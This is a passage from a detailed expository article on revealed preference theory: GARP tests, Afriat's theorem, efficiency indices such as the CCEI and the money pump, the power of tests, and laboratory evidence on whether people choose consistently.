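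Other assumptions do have consequences. If a shopper buys the same bundle at two different sets of relative prices, as someone who buys left and right shoes only in pairs might, the indifference curve must have a corner at that bundle. Dziewulski and colleagues report that no differentiable utility function fits such purchases, even though the purchases may pass SARP. Divisibility also matters, because if every good comes only in whole units, leftover money may be too little to buy anything, and a consistent shopper can then violate GARP. The problem disappears if the shopper can buy at least one good in any quantity, even if the observer has no record of that good.

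Afriat's theorem covers only finite data, whereas Samuelson and Houthakker studied whole demand functions, which specify a purchase for every possible budget. In *A Characterization of Rationalizable Consumer Behavior*, Reny (2014) proved that a set of purchases of any size, finite or infinite, satisfies GARP exactly when some utility function rationalizes it, provided that the function ranks each purchase strictly above anything cheaper. So if a consumer's demand function is inconsistent with utility maximization, some finite list of purchases would show this. This answers the objection that refuting the hypothesis would take infinitely many observations, at least where tastes are stable and the observer knows the prices.

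Reny's method doesn't use the λs. The observer starts from a bundle, finds a receipt on which it was affordable, and notes how much money the consumer would have saved by buying it. The observer then repeats this for the bundle the consumer did buy, and so on up the chain. The starting bundle's utility is minus the largest total saving from any such chain. For the March and April receipts, this gives April's bundle a utility of −1 and March's a utility of 0. A further argument extends the construction to infinite data, where the utility function can still be strictly increasing and free of dents in its indifference curves. But Reny gives examples of infinite data that pass GARP although no concave utility function fits them, and others that no continuous one fits. Concavity and continuity therefore have some content, but only for an observer with infinitely many receipts. Reny notes that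 real data are always finite, and claims no practical advance over Afriat on this point.

### Whether equivalence defeated the programme

Samuelson had set out to do without utility, but the theorems give the conditions under which economists may use it. In *Foundation of Paul Samuelson's Revealed Preference Theory*, first published in 1978, Wong argued that Samuelson's aim had shifted twice. In 1938 he wanted to replace utility theory. In 1948 he offered a method for discovering people's preferences from their purchases. By 1950, after Houthakker's result, he was looking for the observable equivalent of ordinal utility theory. Wong objected that these aims conflict, since a theory designed to avoid preferences cannot also reveal them.

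Samuelson's statements partly support Wong. In 1938 he wanted a theory free of "any vestigial traces of the utility concept". In 1950 he recalled that he had soon realized WARP could provide almost all of a new foundation for utility theory, with integrability as the remaining obstacle. Beck observes that Samuelson also said in 1950 that he had always wanted a theory with the full empirical implications of ordinal utility. That is hard to reconcile with his earlier indifference to the missing symmetry condition.

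Others see more continuity. Moscati (2019), in *Not a behaviorist*, reviewed Samuelson's work as a doctoral student and concluded that he advocated ordinal utility from about the middle of 1938, so it is misleading to portray the young Samuelson as bent on abolishing it. Moscati's earlier history had classed Samuelson as a behaviourist, though it also held that the equivalence result fulfilled his programme. Later in 1938, in a passage Wong quotes in the chapter *A New Theory*, Samuelson wrote that his new starting point yielded "all the elements of the previous analysis", which sounds more like rebuilding a theory than abandoning it. Hands (2014), in *Paul Samuelson and Revealed Preference Theory*, examined the question using Samuelson's archives and argues that revealed preference theory was always a framework containing several sharply different theories.

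Whatever Samuelson intended, the equivalence means that SARP is not a rival to utility theory. Anyone who accepts SARP for demand functions accepts everything that ordinal utility theory implies about demand. WARP might pass for a plain rule of consistency, but SARP looks like a restatement of utility theory. It is hard to see why a person's purchases would avoid cycles of seventeen bundles, most of which the person never compared directly, unless the person had something like a ranking.

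The equivalence does help answer the charge of vacuity, though. In *The Road to Rationalization*, Hands describes how each new version of consumer theory was supposed to have a firmer empirical basis, while economists never agreed on what its empirical content was. Afriat's theorem identifies that content exactly for a finite record of purchases at known prices. The theory rules out the records that violate GARP and no others. Past purchases therefore yield predictions about later ones. Suppose that in May bread and apples both cost 1, and the shopper from March and April spends 5. The shopper can afford March's bundle again, so the May purchase must cost at least as much as that bundle at March prices. With b + a = 5, this requires b + 2a ≥ 6, so the shopper must buy at least one apple. The prediction allows four-fifths of the May budget line, but a shopper who bought five loaves and no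 apples would refute it.

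## How a GARP test is carried out

Purchases fail GARP if some chain of revealed preferences leads back to its starting point and at least one link is strict. Checking every possible chain is impractical for all but the shortest records. Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011), in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, count about 4 × 10²⁵ possible cycles in 26 observations of one household. Varian's 1982 procedure needs only about 26³ = 17,576 simple checks for the same number of observations, because it never lists the cycles.

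### From receipts to a verdict

The procedure, which Crawford and De Rock (2013) review in *Empirical Revealed Preference*, starts from a list of receipts, each with the prices of all the goods and the bundle the shopper bought. It then runs as follows:

1. Work out what every bundle on the list would have cost at every receipt's prices.
2. For each receipt, find the bundles that would have cost no more than the shopper spent, and mark the purchased bundle as ranking above them.
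3. Add the indirect rankings. If a ranks above b and b ranks above c, mark a as ranking above c, and continue until there is nothing left to add. The result is the transitive closure of the direct rankings. A method called Warshall's algorithm finds it in one sweep, by taking each receipt in turn as a possible middle link and checking every pair that it might join.
4. Look for a bundle a that ranks above another bundle b, although a was strictly cheaper than b when the shopper bought b. One such pair means that the purchases fail GARP. If there is none, they pass.

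The three fruit purchases that satisfied WARP but violated SARP show why the third step matters. That step ranks the pear above the apple, because the pear ranks above the plum and the plum above the apple. But on Wednesday the shopper paid 2 for the apple when the pear cost 1, so the purchases fail the GARP test.

Varian's two shopping trips, with (1, 2) bought at prices (1, 2) and (2, 1) bought at prices (2, 1), fail the test even without the third step. Each bundle cost 5 when the other would have cost 4, so each is strictly revealed preferred to the other.

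Suppose the shopper had instead bought (3, 1) on the first trip and (1, 3) on the second. Each purchase still costs 5, but the other bundle would now have cost 7. Neither ranks above the other, and the purchases pass. By Afriat's theorem some utility function must fit them, and the Afriat numbers are easy to find. Give both bundles a utility of 0 and set both λs to 1. Each inequality then reads 0 ≤ 0 + (7 − 5), which is true. For a units of the first good and b of the second, the resulting utility function is

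U = min{a + 2b, 2a + b} − 5.

Both purchases score 0, and nothing the shopper could afford on either trip scores more.

A computer can also test the purchases by searching directly for Afriat numbers, a linear programming problem that is quick to solve. As Crawford and De Rock point out, this method gives estimates of the utility levels as well as the test result. A third method, integer programming, is slow for this purpose but useful for testing more complicated theories.

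### How badly the choices fail

A shopper who overspends by a penny and one who overspends by half the budget can both fail GARP. Economists therefore have several ways to measure how serious a failure is.

The most widely used measure is the critical cost efficiency index (CCEI), which Afriat proposed in 1973. It loosens the test by multiplying what the shopper spent on each receipt by a fraction e, and ranking the purchase above another bundle only if that bundle would have cost no more than the reduced amount. Fewer rankings remain as e gets smaller. The CCEI is the upper limit of the values of e at which the choices pass. A computer finds it by repeatedly halving the range in which it could lie. For Varian's shopper the CCEI is 0.8, because a budget of 0.8 × 5 = 4 is just enough for the other bundle, and any larger budget makes both rankings strict again.

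Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*, interpret the index as a measure of overspending. Under any continuous and strictly increasing utility function, the shopper overspent by at least 20% of the budget on at least one of the trips. If the function ranks the second bundle at least as high as the first, the shopper could have done as well on the first trip by buying the second bundle for 4 instead of 5. If it ranks the first bundle at least as high as the second, the shopper could have made the same saving on the second trip by buying the first bundle. If utility is min{a + 2b, 2a + b}, the shopper never overspent by more than 20%, because both purchases give a utility of 4 and the cheapest way to reach 4 costs 4 on either trip.

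This interpretation suits shopping data, which usually cover only part of what people buy, because someone who gets the same satisfaction from cheaper groceries has more money left for everything else. The interpretation doesn't require shoppers to buy when prices are lowest. Polisson and Quah give the example of someone who buys one unit of each of two goods when both cost 1, and two units of each when both cost 2. Swapping the two bundles would have saved money, but the shopper might have wanted more food in the expensive period for a festival. The purchases pass GARP, and the CCEI is 1.

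The money pump index, which Echenique and colleagues proposed in 2011, measures what a trader could gain from the inconsistency. Imagine a trader who buys (1, 2) for 4 at the second trip's prices and sells it to the shopper for 5 at the first trip's prices. The trader also buys (2, 1) for 4 at the first trip's prices and sells it for 5 at the second's. The profit is 2, out of the 10 that the shopper spent, so the index is 2/10 = 0.2. For a longer cycle of purchases x₁, x₂, …, xₘ at prices p₁, p₂, …, pₘ, the index is

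[p₁·(x₁ − x₂) + p₂·(x₂ − x₃) + … + pₘ·(xₘ − x₁)] / [p₁·x₁ + p₂·x₂ + … + pₘ·xₘ].

The trader is fictional, and Echenique and colleagues take no position on whether real traders exploit people in this way.

Each violating cycle has its own index, so a record with several cycles needs some kind of average. Kader (2026), in *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index*, gives an example with three purchases:

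| Prices | Bundle 1 | Bundle 2 | Bundle 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First purchase | 11 | 8 | 15 |
| Second purchase | 7 | 9 | 8 |
| Third purchase | 12 | 13 | 15 |

The consumer spent 11, 9 and 15 on bundles 1, 2 and 3. Bundles 1 and 2 form a cycle with an index of (3 + 2)/20 = 0.25, and bundles 2 and 3 form one with an index of (1 + 2)/24 = 0.125. The cycle from 1 to 2 to 3 and back to 1 has an index of (3 + 1 + 3)/35 = 0.2. The mean of the three indices is about 0.19.

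Averages like this quickly become impractical to compute. Smeulders, Cherchye and colleagues (2013), in a comment on the original money pump paper, prove that the mean and median are computationally hard, meaning no known method is sure to compute them in a reasonable time for large records. Researchers have therefore looked only at short cycles. Kader instead estimates the averages from random samples of cycles, chosen so that all other cycles can be built from those in each sample. For 396 households that violate GARP, the estimates take seconds and closely match those from cycles of up to four purchases, so using only short cycles appears to have done little harm in that data set.

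The third measure, from Houtman and Maks (1985), is the smallest number of receipts the economist would have to drop for the rest to pass. For Varian's shopper, it is one out of two. For Kader's consumer, it is one out of three, because every cycle includes the second purchase. The measure is easy to understand, but it counts a violation worth a penny the same as one worth half the budget. It is also hard to compute in the worst case, although Kader notes that modern solvers are usually fast.

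### Where the measures mislead

Small changes to Varian's example are enough to make the measures disagree:

| Case | First trip | Second trip | CCEI | Money pump index | Trips to drop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Varian's shopper | (1, 2) at prices (1, 2) | (2, 1) at prices (2, 1) | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 |
| First good dearer on second trip | (1, 2) at prices (1, 2) | (2, 1) at prices (7, 1) | 0.8 | 0.35 | 1 |
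| Equal costs on first trip | (1, 2) at prices (1, 1) | (2, 1) at prices (2, 1) | 1 | 0.125 | 1 |
| Purchases that pass | (3, 1) at prices (1, 2) | (1, 3) at prices (2, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If the first good costs 7 on the second trip, the shopper pays 15 for one bundle when the other would have cost 9. The trader's profit rises from 2 to 7, but the CCEI stays at 0.8 because shrinking the budgets breaks the cycle at its weakest link, which is still the first trip. Echenique and colleagues observe that the size of the other links then has no effect on the CCEI.

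The case of equal costs is more troubling because the CCEI can fail to register a GARP violation. On the first trip both bundles cost 3, so the shopper's choice reveals (1, 2) to be at least as good as (2, 1). On the second trip the shopper paid 5 for (2, 1) when (1, 2) cost 4, so the purchases fail GARP. But any cut in the first budget makes (2, 1) unaffordable and breaks the cycle. The choices therefore pass at every e below 1, and the CCEI is 1, the same as for a perfectly consistent shopper. Echenique and colleagues construct three purchases with a CCEI of 1 and a money pump index arbitrarily close to 1.

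Such cases are common in laboratory data. Murphy and Banerjee (2014), in *A caveat for the application of the critical cost efficiency index*, reviewed four studies and found that in three of them, most violations had a CCEI of 1. A researcher who reported only the index would have missed them. Researchers can avoid this by also reporting the GARP verdict, or by designing the budgets so that exact ties do not occur. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, a paper about testing AI models, proves that random prices prevent the problem. If an experimenter draws each set of prices independently from a continuous range, and each choice depends only on its own budget and uses all of it, then with probability one the CCEI is 1 only when the choices pass GARP.

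The money pump index is positive whenever GARP fails, so it doesn't have this fault, but a small change in purchases can make it jump. If the shopper in the case of equal costs had bought 1.99 units of the second good on the first trip instead of 2, the other bundle would have cost slightly more than the shopper spent. The purchases would then have satisfied GARP, and the index would have fallen from 0.125 to 0.

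Echenique (2021), in *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, questions the common reading of the CCEI as wasted income and shows that someone with less stable preferences can appear more rational by this measure. Suppose that another shopper faces the same two budgets as Varian's shopper, but wants only the first good on the first trip and only the second good on the second. This shopper buys (5, 0) and then (0, 5). Each bundle would have cost 10 on the other trip, so the purchases pass GARP with a CCEI of 1, even though the shopper's tastes reversed completely. Varian's shopper changed less, going from spending a fifth of the budget on the first good to spending four-fifths, but scores 0.8. The money pump index ranks the two shoppers in the same order, so using it instead would not help here.

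Polisson and Quah see no difficulty in interpreting the CCEI, but calling the gap "waste" assumes that the shopper's tastes were stable, which the test was supposed to examine. Their result holds for every fixed utility function, so anyone who thinks the shopper had stable tastes can infer that the shopper overspent. But if the shopper's tastes changed between the trips, the shopper may have wasted nothing on either trip, given their tastes at the time.

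Errors in the data can also produce violations. Supermarket records, for example, may list the shelf price when the customer paid less. Echenique and colleagues use the money pump to check whether such errors could explain a violation. They assume that an extra dollar is worth the same to the shopper on every trip, which makes all the λs in the Afriat inequalities equal. Adding the inequalities around a cycle then shows that a trader could not profit from a consistent shopper at the true prices. Any apparent profit from such a shopper must come from errors in the recorded prices, and one can calculate how much profit errors of a given size would be likely to produce. The test tends to judge shoppers consistent, because it compares the apparent profit with an upper bound on what errors could explain.

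### Testing a stronger theory

GARP allows any increasing utility function, but economists usually make more specific assumptions. They can test these in the same way, by working out what a theory implies for prices and purchases, eliminating everything unobservable, and checking whether the data satisfy what remains. Crawford and De Rock explain that if purchases pass GARP but fail the stricter test, the problem lies in the added assumption, not in utility maximization.

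Subjective expected utility theory assumes that when nobody knows the true probabilities, people maximize expected utility using their own. In *Savage in the Market*, Echenique and Saito (2015) found the exact test of this theory for risk-averse people, to whom an extra unit of money matters less the more they have.

Suppose a rain ticket pays 1 if it rains tomorrow, and a dry ticket pays 1 if it doesn't. In the morning rain tickets cost 2 and dry tickets cost 1, and someone buys two rain tickets and one dry ticket for 5. In the afternoon the prices have swapped, and the same person buys three rain tickets and four dry ones for 11. The morning's bundle would have cost 4 in the afternoon, so the afternoon's purchase reveals a preference for the afternoon's bundle over the morning's. The afternoon's bundle would have cost 10 in the morning, which was more than the buyer spent, so the morning's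 purchase doesn't reveal the opposite preference and the two purchases pass GARP.

However, no subjective probabilities fit both purchases. In the morning, the buyer could have given up a little money if it rained for twice as much if it stayed dry. The buyer had less money for dry weather, where any extra would have mattered at least as much. Turning down this trade therefore makes sense only if rain is at least twice as likely as dry weather. By the same reasoning, the afternoon's purchase makes sense only if dry weather is at least twice as likely as rain.

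Echenique and Saito's axiom extends this reasoning to any number of purchases and states of the world. It applies to any list of pairs of payoffs in which the larger payoff is on the left of each pair, and every state and every purchase appears as often on the left as on the right. Each pair has a price ratio, which is the price of the left-hand payoff divided by the price of the right-hand one. The axiom requires that the product of these ratios never exceed 1.

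The counting rule works because a buyer with subjective probability μ for a state chooses a payoff x at which μu′(x) = λp, where u′(x) is the utility of a little more money, p is the price of money in that state, and λ is the value of a little more to spend. When states and purchases balance, the unobservable μs and λs cancel out. The product of the price ratios then equals a product of ratios of u′, each of them at most 1 because u′ falls as payoffs rise. For the ticket buyer, pairing the morning's two rain tickets with its one dry ticket, and the afternoon's four dry tickets with its three rain tickets, gives a product of 2/1 × 2/1 = 4, so the purchases violate the axiom.

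Echenique and Saito prove that purchases satisfy the axiom exactly when some subjective probabilities and some risk-averse utility function account for them. All purchases that fail GARP violate the axiom, but so do some that pass GARP, such as the ticket buyer's. The theory therefore has more empirical content than utility maximization alone. A weaker theory allows money to be worth more in some states than in others, as it might be to someone who needs a taxi when it rains. The ticket purchases pass the test of this weaker theory, which compares payoffs only within the same state.

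But adding an assumption doesn't always add content. Economists often assume that, at fixed prices, spending on each good rises in a straight line with income. Crawford and De Rock report that if the line need not start at zero, and no two sets of recorded prices are proportional, testing this assumption amounts to testing GARP. Rival theories can also be hard to tell apart. Echenique and Saito show that in some situations no purchases could distinguish subjective expected utility from maxmin expected utility, in which a person considers several sets of probabilities and judges each option by the set that gives it the lowest expected utility. In other cases, which the supplement to *Savage in the Market* describes, purchases generated by other theories do violate the axiom for subjective expected utility.

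## How much a GARP test could detect

A shopper who passes a GARP test may be consistent, or may have faced budgets on which almost anyone would pass. To tell which, an economist has to work out how often someone who was not maximizing anything would have failed the test. That rate depends on the prices and incomes the shopper faced.

### Budgets that never cross

Varian's shopper failed GARP on two trips with the budgets a + 2b = 5 and 2a + b = 5. If the second budget were 12 instead of 5, nobody who spent the whole budget on each trip could fail, even though relative prices change by a factor of four. Any bundle from the first budget would cost at most 10 at the second trip's prices, so the shopper could buy it on the second trip with money left over. Any bundle that uses up the 12 would have cost at least 6 on the first trip, when the shopper had only 5. The second purchase therefore always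 ranks above the first, and the first never ranks above the second.

The same is true of any number of budgets if each lies wholly inside the next. Each purchase is then revealed preferred only to purchases from smaller budgets, so no chain of preferences can lead back to its start.

Varian applied his 1982 procedure to annual US consumption data, and the data satisfied GARP. But incomes had risen so much that most years' budgets covered nearly everything affordable in earlier years. Andreoni, Gillen and Harbaugh (2013), in *The Power of Revealed Preference Tests*, credit Blundell, Browning and Crawford with the general point that annual data test GARP weakly because incomes grow while relative prices stay fairly stable.

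An extra assumption can make a test on such data more demanding. Tastes are homothetic if, at fixed prices, someone with twice the income buys twice as much of everything. Suppose the shopper with 12 to spend buys 4.8 units of the first good and 2.4 of the second. If the shopper's tastes are homothetic, they would have bought (2, 1) with a budget of 5 at the same prices. Varian's shopper bought that bundle, so the choices again contradict the first trip. In 1988 Mansur and McDonald applied this assumption to 27 years of aggregate data, and found the data broadly consistent with it and with GARP. Blundell and colleagues instead estimated how purchases change with income, and used the estimates to compare choices on budgets that do cross. Their data mostly passed too. Both results are better evidence for maximization than Varian's, but the first depends on tastes being homothetic and the second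 on the estimates being right.

### Shoppers who choose at random

Gary Becker suggested in 1962 that economists consider consumers who pick at random from their budget lines. Bronars (1987), in *The Power of Nonparametric Tests of Preference Maximization*, turned this idea into a measure of power, which remains the most popular one:

1. Take the prices and total spending from a real shopper's receipts.
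2. For each receipt, draw a bundle at random from the budget line, with every point on the line equally likely.
3. Run the GARP test on these invented purchases.
4. Repeat many times. The share of invented shoppers who fail is the power of the test.

The power of the test can be calculated exactly for Varian's two budgets. The budget lines cross where the shopper buys 5/3 units of each good. The first purchase can contribute to a violation only if it would have been affordable on the second trip, which requires more than 5/3 units of the second good. The first line runs from 0 to 5/2 units of that good, so the purchase must fall in the last third of the line. By symmetry, the second purchase must also fall in one third of its line. A shopper who chooses at random fails only if both purchases fall in these thirds, which has a probability of 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, so eight out of nine such shoppers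 would pass.

Other prices would not help much. With two goods and two budgets, the critical shares of the two lines always add up to less than 1, so the power, which is their product, is always below 1/4. If the prices were (1, 1.1) and (1.1, 1), the power would be about 0.23, but a shopper who failed would have wasted very little money, and Bronars's measure does not account for the size of a failure.

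More trips help a great deal. Suppose the shopper faces each of Varian's budgets n times. A random shopper fails if at least one purchase on each budget falls in the critical third, which has a probability of (1 − (2/3)ⁿ)²:

| Total trips | Chance that a random shopper fails |
| --- | --- |
| 2 | 11% |
| 4 | 31% |
| 10 | 75% |
| 20 | 97% |

Real budgets are rarely so regular, so economists usually estimate the test's power by simulation. *A Lower Bound for the Power of Nonparametric Tests* (Aizcorbe 1991) gives algebraic formulas for calculating a minimum power without simulation.

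### Pass rates and predictive success

A pass rate means little without the rate at which random shoppers would pass. In 1991 Reinhard Selten proposed measuring predictive success as r − a, where r is the share of people who pass and a, the "area", is the share of all possible outcomes that would pass. In tests of GARP, a is usually one minus Bronars's power. The measure runs from −1 to 1, and zero means that people pass as often as random shoppers would. On Varian's two budgets a is 8/9, so even if every shopper passed, predictive success would be only 0.11.

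In *How demanding is the revealed preference approach to demand?*, Beatty and Crawford (2011) applied Selten's measure to shopping data from a large, nationally representative panel of Spanish consumers. They asked whether a high pass rate was a triumph for economic theory or a sign that "almost anything goes". They concluded that the measure can radically change how well the theory appears to perform.

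Demuynck (2015), in *Statistical inference for measures of predictive success*, added confidence intervals and applied them to 671 Spanish households, each with eight quarters of spending on 14 categories of goods. All of the households bought tobacco in every quarter. Besides GARP, Demuynck tested three theories of how people plan spending over time. The life-cycle theory assumes that past consumption does not affect present tastes. The habit theory lets last quarter's smoking affect this quarter's tastes, and the addiction-stock theory lets all past smoking do so, with an effect that wears off. The pass rates below follow from the measures that Demuynck reports:

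| Theory | Households that pass | Random shoppers that pass | Predictive success | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GARP | 92% | 91% | 0.012 | −0.008 to 0.033 |
| Life cycle | 0.15% | 0.02% | 0.001 | −0.002 to 0.004 |
| Habit | 26% | 23% | 0.033 | 0.000 to 0.066 |
| Addiction stock | 53% | 38% | 0.151 | 0.113 to 0.188 |

The 92% pass rate gives little support to utility maximization, because random shoppers with the same budgets would have passed almost as often. The households may still have been maximizing utility, but the test could not distinguish them from people who don't. The 8% of households that failed are more informative, because their choices contradict the hypothesis unless their tastes changed or the records contain errors.

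The life-cycle theory also scores close to zero, for the opposite reason. It is so demanding that almost no random shoppers pass, but only one of the 671 households passes either. The score alone cannot distinguish a theory that rules out too little from one that is wrong about most people. Demuynck also tries dividing r by a, which gives the life-cycle theory the highest score of the four based on that one household. Selten derived the subtraction from a set of axioms, but Crawford and De Rock note that other axioms would lead to other formulas.

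Low power supports only one of the five complaints called "vacuous", that the data at hand could hardly have refuted the hypothesis. Low power does not make the hypothesis true by definition or impossible to refute, because other budgets can test the same hypothesis severely. Aguiar and Kashaev (2026), in *GARP-EFM*, examine an experiment in which 154 people each chose from 50 budgets over three goods, and only 20 passed.

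Aguiar and Kashaev also find that GARP can help predict what such people will do. They trained a general forecasting model on simulated shoppers whose purchases satisfy GARP, then used it to forecast the real subjects' choices. The training reduced the error by 31% for the next choice and by 17–18% over the next five to fifteen. This is some evidence against the complaint that the theory predicts little of interest. But a model trained on simulated shoppers who chose at random would also have learned that purchases must add up to the budget, so GARP may account for only part of the improvement.

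### Whether random choice is the right comparison

Few people shop by picking a random point on a budget line, and the power of a test can change completely when a different alternative to rational choice is assumed. On Varian's budgets, the critical third of each line is where the shopper spends more than two-thirds of the money on the more expensive good. Someone who spends a random share between one-third and two-thirds on each good never fails the test, while someone who always spends three-quarters of the budget on the more expensive good always fails. The power is therefore 0 against the first shopper, 1 against the second, and 1/9 against one who picks points at random from the whole line. Crawford and De Rock see no obvious benchmark among the many alternatives to rational choice.

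Andreoni and colleagues suggest building artificial subjects by drawing each choice from those that the real subjects made on the same budget. If real people never spend everything on one good, the artificial subjects won't either, which makes the comparison more realistic. But if all the real subjects had the same consistent tastes, any mixture of their choices would be consistent too, and the measured power would be zero however well the experimenter had chosen the budgets.

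The Afriat power index, also from Andreoni and colleagues, doesn't require an alternative to utility maximization. It measures how much the budgets would have to grow before choices that pass GARP would fail. Take the shopper who bought (3, 1) and (1, 3) on Varian's budgets. Each bundle would have cost 7 on the other trip, so the budgets would have to grow by just over 40% to produce a violation. If the shopper had bought (1.8, 1.6) and (1.6, 1.8), each bundle would have cost 5.2 on the other trip, and an increase of just over 4% would be enough. The second pair comes closer to failing, so the test is more sensitive for those choices, even though the budgets, and therefore Bronars's measure, are the same in both cases.

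A GARP test's chance of detecting inconsistency depends partly on how close people's choices fall to the points where their budgets cross. In an experiment by Andreoni and John Miller, subjects divided money between themselves and another person, and their choices clustered near those points. In a later experiment that Andreoni ran with Harbaugh, subjects chose between gambles. They faced more budgets, and their choices were more widely scattered. The gambling experiment produced more violations, but Andreoni and colleagues consider the sharing experiment's design more efficient because its budgets crossed near the choices people actually made. Boccardi similarly objects that Beatty and Crawford's measure does not account for how the observed choices affect the chance of catching an inconsistent person.

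### How many observations are enough

Gauthier, Malhotra and Troccoli Moretti (2026), in *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis*, ask how many purchases it takes to catch a consumer who departs from rationality by a given amount. Their consumer follows a fixed rule, which may or may not maximize utility, and the analyst sees what the consumer buys on randomly drawn budgets. They assume that the rule is smooth, in the sense that a small change in prices or income changes purchases by at most L times as much. The argument then runs as follows:

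1. With enough observations, any two smooth rules that fit all the purchases must be close to each other on average, including on budgets that the analyst has not seen.
2. The consumer's actual rule fits the purchases, so any other smooth rule that fits them must be close to it.
3. If the actual rule is further than ε from every smooth rule that maximizes utility, no such rule can fit the purchases, and the test rejects the consumer.

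A consumer who does maximize utility never fails, so all the uncertainty is about missing one who doesn't. For ℓ goods, the number of observations that guarantees a power of at least 1 − δ grows in proportion to

(1/ε²) × [ln²(1/ε) × (L/ε)^(ℓ+1) + ln(1/δ)].

Raising the power adds little to the sample size bound because δ appears only inside a logarithm. Detecting smaller departures adds much more, since halving ε multiplies the main term by at least 2^(ℓ+3), which is 32 for two goods and about 131,000 for the 14 categories in Demuynck's data. These sample sizes are sufficient but may be far larger than necessary. Gauthier and colleagues describe their theorems mainly as existence results, since an analyst seldom knows L or how the budgets were drawn. Their simulations show that samples of ordinary size can have very different power for different theories, which helps explain why some theories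 are rarely rejected.

The result also covers a different kind of inconsistency from Bronars's benchmark. That benchmark suits people with no habits, because its random shopper may buy quite different things on two nearly identical budgets. Gauthier and colleagues' consumer cannot do this, so their benchmark suits people with steady but inconsistent habits.

### Which axioms data can refute

Power concerns what a particular set of budgets could reveal, but a theory may also contain claims that no data could ever refute. Chambers, Echenique and Shmaya (2014), in *The Axiomatic Structure of Empirical Content*, define a theory's empirical content as the least restrictive theory that rules out the same observations.

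They prove that this content always consists of axioms of one form, each of which says that certain observations never occur together. Transitivity is an example. Write x R y if the observer has seen that x is at least as good as y for the agent, and x R̃ y if the observer has seen that it is not. The axiom is then

for all x, y and z: not (x R y and y R z and x R̃ z).

Three observations can refute this, but no observation can refute the claim that the agent ranks every pair of options, because failing to see the agent compare two options is not evidence that the agent cannot compare them. The observer can refute only the narrower claim that x R̃ y and y R̃ x never occur together.

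Assuming that a utility function represents a preference ordering also adds nothing that data could refute. No utility function represents an ordering that puts bread first and uses apples only to break ties, but any finite list of choices made from that ordering fits some utility function. Chambers and colleagues conclude that maximizing a utility function and maximizing a preference ordering have the same empirical content. They also show that this content disappears if the observer can record only R and never R̃, because constant utility would then fit any record. Similarly, someone who cannot record that a swan is not white cannot refute "All swans are white."

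Assumptions that cannot be tested separately can be testable together. Maximization without local nonsatiation fits any purchases, because if utility is constant, every choice maximizes it. Local nonsatiation without maximization also fits any purchases, because it doesn't say how tastes affect what people buy. Together the two assumptions imply GARP, which purchases can violate. So critics who show that each assumption is irrefutable on its own have not shown that the theory is irrefutable.

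The theorem also applies to theories in which a person has several "selves" with different rankings, and a rule such as majority vote settles each comparison. Chambers and colleagues prove that finite data can refute every claim such a theory makes about the person's overall ranking, provided that the number of selves and the rule are fixed, and that the rule treats all options alike and compares each pair separately. This holds even though infinitely many options allow infinitely many sets of rankings, which might seem to support Boland's argument about endless possible explanations. If the number of selves is unlimited, the theory loses this content, because majority voting among enough selves can produce any pattern of pairwise preferences, including cycles.

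How much data a test may need also depends on the form of the axioms. Two purchases are always enough to show a violation of WARP. SARP and GARP are infinite lists of axioms, one for each length of chain, and no fixed number of purchases is enough to reveal every violation. Some inconsistent consumers would pass any test that uses ten purchases, whatever the budgets, because their shortest cycle involves eleven.

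## What the tests have found in people and animals

Most people who face enough varied budgets fail GARP, though usually by only a few per cent of their spending. It took economists a long time to establish this because their first records came from household surveys. Sippel (1994) recounts in *An Experiment on the Pure Theory of Consumer's Behaviour* that surveys in Michigan, Denmark and Switzerland all found inconsistent households. But when a survey runs for months, economists can't tell whether a household is inconsistent or its tastes have changed. A family with a freezer may also buy meat one week and none the next, regardless of price.

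In 1973 Raymond Battalio and colleagues used a more controlled setting, a psychiatric hospital where 38 patients earned tokens for work and spent them in the hospital's store. Prices changed sharply from week to week. Half of the patients made inconsistent choices, although mistakes in counting the goods could explain all but two of these cases. Some patients also got goods elsewhere, such as food from visiting relatives.

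### In the laboratory

Sippel's own experiment avoided most of these problems. Subjects came to the laboratory one at a time and spent an hour there with nothing to do except consume what they had chosen. The eight goods included video clips, a computer game, magazines, coffee and sweets. Each subject chose a bundle for each of ten budgets, knowing that they would receive one of the ten, picked at random, so they had a reason to take every choice seriously. Their tastes also had little time to change. Sippel set the prices so that the budgets crossed often. In the published version, Sippel (1997), most subjects violated the axioms.

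Easier tests produce fewer failures. In *A Study of Consumer Behavior Using Laboratory Data* (2004), Février and Visser had residents of a French city buy real products on five budgets, and 29% violated GARP. Andreoni and Miller (2002) had 176 subjects share money, with giving cheap on some budgets and expensive on others. Most subjects faced eight budgets, and only 18 of the 176 violated GARP.

Children's choices are also considerably more consistent than random ones, even at age 7. In *Garp for kids* (2001), Berry, Harbaugh and Krause gave 7-year-olds, 11-year-olds and undergraduates 11 choices between bundles of snacks. About 26% of the 7-year-olds passed, compared with 62% of the 11-year-olds and 65% of the undergraduates. Mathematical ability made no difference, which suggests that passing doesn't require much calculation.

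Later experiments used many more budgets. Choi, Fisman, Gale and Kariv (2007) showed 93 students 50 budget lines on a computer screen. Each point on a line was a pair of payoffs, one for each of two possible outcomes, and the students picked one point per line. The outcomes were equally likely for 47 of the students, while the other 46 were told the probabilities were one-third and two-thirds. David Ahn and colleagues extended the design to three outcomes in the experiment that only 20 of 154 people passed. The subjects knew that one outcome had a probability of one-third, but not how the remaining two-thirds was divided between the other two.

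In *Ever since Ellsberg*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) reanalysed those 154 sets of choices and found that the failures were mostly small. The median subject had a CCEI of 0.964, so cutting that subject's budgets by 3.6% would remove every violation. Daniel Ellsberg argued in 1961 that people dislike unknown odds. The unknown odds in these choices did not make people noticeably less consistent, since the median CCEI was only slightly higher, at 0.968, in a matching experiment where 168 subjects knew all the odds.

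Checking long chains of preferences also added little to checking pairs. All 134 subjects who failed GARP had at least one pair of purchases in direct conflict. For all but four of the 154 subjects, the CCEI was the same whether Dembo and colleagues checked only pairs or chains of every length. A count of cycles would have been misleading, because the median subject had 10 and a few had over ten million.

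### In shops and in the population

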